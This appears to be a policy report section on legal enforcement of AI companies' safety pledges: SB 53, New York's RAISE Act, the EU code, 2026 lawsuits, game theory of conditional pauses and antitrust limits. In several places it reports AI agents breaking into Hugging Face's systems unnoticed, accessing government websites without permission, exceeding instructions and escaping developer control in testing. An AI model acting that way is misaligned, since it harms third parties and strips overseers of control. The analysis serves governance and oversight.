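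A company might also argue that its statements about safety are part of a political debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument in *Kasky v. Nike*. Critics had accused it of using sweatshops in Asia, and it replied with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, saying among other things that its suppliers paid their factory workers according to local law. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer protection laws, claiming these statements were false.

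In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It treated Nike's statements as commercial speech because a business had made them, the audience included likely customers, and they described facts about the business's own operations. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without deciding the issue. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, so no court ruled on whether its statements were true.

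An AI company's announcement at the White House about how it tests its models seems to meet all three conditions, but an executive's opinion about whether Congress should regulate AI doesn't. Many speeches include both. The ruling binds only California's courts, but several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

Kasky couldn't bring the same case today, because in 2004 California's voters limited private lawsuits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can count the resources it diverted to respond to a company's conduct as such a loss. The attorney general can sue without showing any loss.

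### State laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) avoids much of the argument over puffery. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks, and SB 53 also makes following them a legal duty.

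The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from its own staff's use of a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company can choose its own thresholds, even undemanding ones.

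SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from internal use.

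Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but a single fine wouldn't outweigh the profit from releasing a major model early.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's more closely. The table compares the two laws and includes the agreed amendments.

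| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describe the company's "approach" to each subject | Describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject |
| Important changes | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | Publish them with reasons within 30 days |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
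| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the financial regulator |
| Private lawsuits over a broken framework | No | No |

New York's law also follows California's in barring materially misleading statements. The phrase "in detail" could turn out to be the most useful in New York's law, because the more a company describes, the easier it is to check the description against what the company does. The version that legislators first passed was much tougher. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both states' laws also face a federal threat, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI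 laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

The 30-day rule requires a company to explain a change to its framework afterward, but not to give notice beforehand. A company could therefore weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and publish its reasons the next month, when it would be too late for the public to object. A joint pledge could close this gap by requiring advance notice, which an amendment clause should do anyway.

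### How SB 53 has worked so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk, and the group said this level required protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra protections only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

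The dispute shows how a vague clause can still protect a company after a law makes the clause binding. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, but someone still has to interpret what OpenAI wrote. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

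In September the group made a second accusation, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to judge, because it is easier to check whether a document was published than whether a safeguard was necessary.

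SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said that settling for a narrower law was a mistake.

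SB 53 can make a promise in a joint pledge legally enforceable without any new legislation. The accord could require each signatory to copy its auditing promise into its published framework. A large developer that then skipped the audit would be breaking California law as well as the accord, unless it had already removed the promise from its framework. Even if the promise was never copied, a company that falsely claimed to have passed its audit could be making an illegal statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

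### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ties a voluntary pledge to a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models, but it leaves the details fairly open. The code, published in July 2025, fills them in. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, which should mean less paperwork and more certainty. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove compliance some other way.

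The code is firmer on thresholds than the Seoul commitments. Companies still choose how much risk to accept, but they must define that level in advance, in measurable terms, and release a model only if every risk is below it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code is weaker on publication, because most of the detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public gets summaries only in some cases.

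Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The big Chinese developers didn't sign either.

The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them only on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation in California. The power is so new that nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will use it, or how much more patient it will be with signatories.

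### Which of the 2026 lawsuits rest on a promise

Several lawsuits filed in the second half of 2026 concern AI safety. Reports often mention them together, but the company's own assurances matter in only some of them.

California's case against OpenAI comes closest to enforcing a promise. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the state argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Hundreds of its agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. "Strict control" might be vague enough to count as puffery, but "constant oversight" is harder to defend if nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack.

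*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state is asking for a court order, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. Small penalties per violation can add up to a large sum, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

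OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since the attack (quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its testing. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The case is at an early stage, and the state's claims are still allegations.

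The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten claims, including four of deceptive and unfair practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation. The others concern negligence, defective products and public nuisance. OpenAI's lawyers will probably call "safe" puffery, and Florida would have a stronger case if it relied on specific statements about what ChatGPT would refuse to do.

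On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. If it granted the order, OpenAI would be legally required to accept outside checks. OpenAI voluntarily promised something similar in the White House accord, which it signed the day after Florida's request.

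The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't depend on a promise. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed it on 29 September, the day of the accord. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops developers from defending themselves by saying their AI acted autonomously.

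LASST's suit against OpenAI mainly seeks a court order against further attacks, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI would face the same claim if it had never said anything about safety. It calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST will probably have to show why it can sue over an attack on someone else's servers, and that OpenAI acted "knowingly", although OpenAI says it didn't notice the attack.

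Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their lawsuit rests on warnings instead of promises. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement in its registration document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

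The groups use these statements to argue that the companies know their work is dangerous and have no realistic plan to make it safe. They can argue this even if no company broke a promise, but a judge would have to accept that building advanced AI is itself an unlawful business practice, which goes much further than punishing a false statement. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

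Securities law gives Anthropic a reason to warn investors about catastrophic risk, because a company that discloses a danger is harder to sue when it happens. The Public Citizen suit uses the same warning as evidence against the company. If the suit succeeds, other companies' lawyers will probably advise executives to say less about danger, and the public would lose some useful information.

None of these cases seems to rest on the White House or Seoul pledges, and neither does the antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers brought in September over executives' support for slowing AI. The lawyers who most want to hold AI companies to account have found ordinary advertising, hacking and nuisance law more useful than three years of joint promises.

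### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

Enforcing voluntary promises may lead companies to promise less. In California, a company can lose $1 million for missing a commitment but nothing for never making one, which makes an ambitious framework a liability. Privacy policies give this worry some support. After regulators began enforcing them, many companies wrote long policies that reserved the right to do almost anything with users' data, which let them comply without protecting much privacy.

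The evidence from AI frameworks is thin but partly consistent with this. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents lets a company make legally binding promises in one and more ambitious promises in the other. The law's ban on false statements may still cover what Anthropic says about the voluntary policy, but the duty to comply applies to the compliance framework.

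OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project also fits the objection, since the company read its own framework narrowly once the law could enforce it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the decision. Competition with other developers is at least as plausible an explanation. Nobody has yet compared all the frameworks before and after the law in a way that could separate the two explanations.

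However, in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) connects the change to the attack on Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Whatever the motive, a large developer can evidently prefer stricter rules when its rivals have to follow them too.

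Even if companies do promise less, the public may not be worse off. Customers and governments can plan around a modest promise that a company keeps, but they may skip precautions of their own because of an ambitious one that it quietly drops. The public would be worse off if enforcement discouraged companies from taking steps they would otherwise have taken. A shorter framework isn't proof of that, since a company could remove a promise to test for 30 days and still test for 30 days.

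Lawmakers can decide which subjects a framework must cover, as California and New York do, so that a company can't avoid liability by leaving out theft or internal use. They could also set minimum standards for what the framework says about each subject. A company that declines to sign the European code still has to obey the AI Act and gives up an easier way of proving compliance, so it gains much less by promising nothing.

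## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A voluntary pledge, unlike a law, can't make every company accept the same burden, so a company considering a demanding promise has to guess what its rivals will do. The guess hardly matters for a small promise, such as publishing a test report, because the company loses little if nobody else does the same. But a company that stops training its best model for six months could lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that carries on.

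In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Simply asking everyone to stop has already failed once. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and tens of thousands of people signed it. No lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

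A conditional commitment makes one company's promise depend on what other companies do. The simplest version is "we will pause if you do".

### Two companies and a pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by letting the other down, but if both do this, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented numbers below show how this could apply to a pause. They represent everything a company cares about, including its profits and the value it puts on avoiding a disaster.

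| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| A pauses | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to continue AI development or pause it. If B continues, A gets a payoff of 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

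Suppose that both companies promise to pause. A verifier has probability v of catching a company that secretly continues, and a company that is caught incurs a penalty F. Cheating on a rival that pauses is then worth 4 − v × F on average, while keeping the promise is worth 3. Mutual pausing therefore holds only if v × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 3 and a one-in-four chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.25 and the pause fails. With the same penalty and a one-in-two chance, cheating is worth only 2.5, so both companies do better by keeping the promise.

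Even then, each company will pause only if it expects the other to pause. If A thinks B will cheat, A gets 0 by pausing and 0.5 by cheating as well (2 minus an average penalty of 1.5), so it cheats. A conditional commitment makes promising less risky because A can end its own pause once it learns that B has broken the promise, provided A finds out quickly.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice, including that more than two companies are in the race. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a pause, the chance that all six kept it would be 53%, and one company that broke it could take customers from the other five.

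Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because a penalty written into an American pledge doesn't apply to a Chinese developer that never signed. If that developer keeps going, a pause is worth less than 3 to the companies that take part. If it is worth less than 2, they would rather race, and no penalty for cheating would persuade them to sign. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international deal.

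Repeated play makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two companies face the same choice repeatedly and never trust each other again after a breach. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it expects more than one further round on average, cheating leaves it worse off, even without a fine. But AI companies may not expect many rounds. If a company thinks a few months' lead would let its AI build the next, much stronger generation, it might expect to win before anyone could respond.

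### When the promise starts and when it lapses

Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anyone drafting a promise that depends on rivals must also decide how many companies have to sign before it takes effect.

Treaties often take effect only after enough countries ratify them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which governments agreed in 1997, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. The treaty came into force in 2005.

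A pledge that takes effect once a set number of companies join would work badly for AI, because five small developers could meet the threshold while the leaders kept training. The pledge should instead list in an annex the developers whose absence would make a pause pointless. Requiring all of them to join would let any one of them block the pause, while requiring too few would leave the signatories exposed to rivals that keep training. Requiring "all but one of the companies in the annex" might be a reasonable compromise, unless the missing company is the leader.

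Companies must also choose who certifies that a rival has broken its promise. A company that wants to resume training has a reason to accuse a rival, so it shouldn't be the judge. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. Under the main such agreement, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, no neutral body had the power to settle accusations of cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States kept to the treaty for more than four years while believing that Russia was cheating, then withdrew in 2019.

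A secret training run leaves little public trace until the company releases the model. An AI pause therefore needs a neutral verifier that can see how much computing power each company is using and for what.

The drafter must also choose whether the promise lapses at once or after a cure period, during which the company at fault can fix the breach. An immediate lapse means honest companies lose less ground, but one mistaken report could end the pause. A cure period protects against mistakes and small breaches, but it also gives a deliberate cheat extra time. For a pause of a few months, a cure period of about a week seems about right. A drafter can also make the lapse temporary, letting the other companies resume only until the verifier confirms that the breach has ended.

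### How "only if others do" becomes an excuse

Making a pledge conditional on what rivals do can protect a sincere company, but it can also let an insincere one promise something it never expects to do. If every company waits for the others to pause first, none of them will pause, even though all of them can truthfully say they are willing to.

Felstead discusses a promise of this kind that Anthropic had published by June 2026. The company wrote that it expected to slow down, or even stop for a while, if the other leading developers did the same and could prove it. It was unusual for a leading company to say this in public. But "expect" is weaker than "will", the sentence named no rivals and set no date, and nobody had a way to verify a pause. Anthropic could have kept this promise for years without slowing down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific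 American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down.

What a company does to bring a condition about helps show whether the condition is sincere or an excuse, though there is no sure test. A company that wants a verified pause can pay for research on verification, let inspectors in before its rivals do, and say which companies it is waiting for. It can also set a date for reporting what it will do if they don't join. Some companies' frameworks have the opposite kind of condition, which lets the company loosen its safeguards if a rival does.

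The clause below is illustrative, with invented numbers, annexes and dates.

> Each company shall stop training any model above the limit in Annex A for 90 days, starting when five of the six companies in Annex B have signed. If a signatory breaks this promise, the verifier shall tell the others within three days. If the signatory has not stopped seven days later, the others may resume until the verifier confirms that it has stopped. If five companies have not signed by 31 March 2027, each signatory shall publish within 14 days what it will do alone, and by when.

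The last sentence is meant to stop companies from using the condition as a permanent excuse to wait, though a company could still publish a weak plan. The clause also carries a serious antitrust risk, so companies shouldn't sign anything like it without legal protection.

### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In September, chief executives took up the idea of slowing down, which open letters had raised earlier. Siddiqui (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had discussed at an OpenAI staff meeting the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own plan a day or two later.

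In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment.

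His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step unilaterally.

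This design is better than that of Anthropic's earlier statement, because the unconditional step helps make the conditional ones possible. Evaluators inside each company could eventually verify a slowdown, which would raise v in the example above. But Amodei's essay doesn't commit Anthropic to a particular slowdown if its rivals agree to one.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also agreed that development needed to slow. His proposal for companies to test each other's models would include "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", according to Rubio-Licht. That would address part of the problem of foreign rivals if the Chinese companies accepted, but testing finished models doesn't slow training. SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have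 announced a pause of its own.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and the pause didn't depend on what its rivals did. It stopped after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the company's second in three months.

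The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are concrete, but OpenAI alone decided that they were enough. An eleven-day pause was also a much smaller sacrifice than the pauses of several months or years that some critics want.

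OpenAI moved closer to a conditional position in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for combining collective action among companies with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. It went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Anyone drafting such a limit would have to define how much smarter than people a model is and get every leading developer to accept the definition. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described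 to staff three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would find agreement difficult.

### What Anthropic's own slowdown achieves

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's essay, proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

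Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long, expensive first stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January 2027. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

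Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time each of these steps would buy.

| Step | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
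| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two milestones |

A six-week pause in a training run is estimated to delay the company's progress by only a few days, because its other research continues. Staff can keep using existing models to look for better methods, and the delayed run can then use what they find. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were three times higher, the delay would still be much shorter than six weeks. A joint pledge to slow down should therefore specify which activities have to stop, since a pause in one stage of training may barely affect the others.

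Critics wanted far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to about 50. After the 14-day promise, Häggström changed the offered speed to 85 km/h. Lifland was kinder about the waiting period and thought trying it would be useful practice.

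### Whether one company can draw others in

Amodei thinks one company's example can influence its rivals considerably. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for a company in the lead. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

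Embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for his view. Anthropic promised to admit them, OpenAI said within days that it would follow, and the White House accord later that month included an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, since other forces were pushing the same way, including the Hugging Face attack and pressure from the White House. Admitting evaluators is also a fairly small burden, because a company gives up some privacy and staff time but isn't stopped from releasing a model.

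The evidence on slowing down is much weaker. OpenAI's September pause followed problems with its own agents. Anthropic's six-week delay came two months later, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. Neither seems to have led Google, Meta or SpaceXAI to announce a similar pause. At the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies.

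One-sided steps can probably draw others in when they require little sacrifice and are easy to see, but not when they would make a company fall behind in the race. In the two-company example, A's pause doesn't make pausing B's best choice. It might still help if B is willing to cooperate and only doubts whether A is, but then A has to give up enough to convince B. Rivals can learn little from a delay of a few days about whether Anthropic would accept one of several months.

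The leader's motives also make its call for a slowdown harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. A leader gives up the most by pausing alone, but it gains if everyone slows down and keeps their current places. Rivals may therefore want the leader to slow down first, while the leader wants everyone to slow down together.

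### Why antitrust law distrusts a joint pause

Companies that agree to slow down together face a legal problem that a company slowing down alone doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. When rival steelmakers agree to make less steel, customers pay more. Similarly, an agreement between AI companies to stop improving their models may leave subscribers paying the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them.

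A safety motive might not protect a joint pledge from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is unsafe. Felstead thinks courts might be more generous about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court and risk paying triple damages.

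The clauses that make a pause enforceable also make it easier to attack in court. In the two-company example, a pause holds only if detection is likely and the penalty is large enough. A written duty to stop, an inspector and a penalty would meet those conditions, but they would also help prove that the companies had agreed to limit output. A vague pledge lacks these terms, which makes it legally safer but less useful.

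### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

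The subscribers' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

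The obvious weakness in the antitrust case is that executives can share an opinion about the speed of AI, and even act on it, without agreeing to limit anything. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege more than parallel behaviour to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on this case yet, but it may already discourage companies from making clear conditional offers in public, because "we will slow down if you do" sounds a lot like an invitation to agree.

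Altman's position that safety work needn't wait is sensible for much of that work. A company needs no waiver to improve its own security, admit evaluators or delay its own model. The waiver matters for step two of Amodei's plan, in which competitors would agree on limits. Amodei's view that some coordination needs legal protection is therefore compatible with Altman's.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", suggesting that the companies want to protect their market position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for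 more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from antitrust experts with a range of political views. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Their opposition is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared Congress would write a rule that soon went out of date. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

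### Clauses that carry less risk

Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter gives a company some reassurance before it signs, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit. One expert preferred a standard-setting organisation, and the proposed industry standards body might fill that role. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

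The table ranks some possible clauses by risk. The rows on separate decisions, auditors, joint pauses and statutes follow Felstead's analysis, and the others are inferences from the same principles. No court has ruled on any of these clauses in an AI agreement.

| Clause | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low | The companies have no agreement to limit output |
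| A statute requires every company to stop at a set threshold | Low | The companies are obeying a law |
| Companies share security flaws and incident reports | Fairly low | The risk rises if they also share prices or launch plans |
| Companies agree on common safety tests | Fairly low | The risk rises if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
| Each company hires the same auditor under a separate contract, and the auditor can trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test may stop another company's work |
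| Companies agree to stop training together, with penalties for cheating | High | A court could treat this as a plain limit on output |

The redrafted auditor clause, with its hold on releasing unsafe models, would probably fall somewhere in the middle. It stops a company only when an outsider makes a serious finding about that company's own model. But competitors wrote the rule and can vote to change it, so they should ask for a business review letter first. They should also keep launch dates and other commercial plans out of their meetings.

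The safest route to a full joint pause is a law that sets the threshold and requires companies to stop when they reach it. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could use it to say which kinds of pause they would judge under the rule of reason, and companies could then draft a pledge that fits.

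## Scoring whether signatories kept their word

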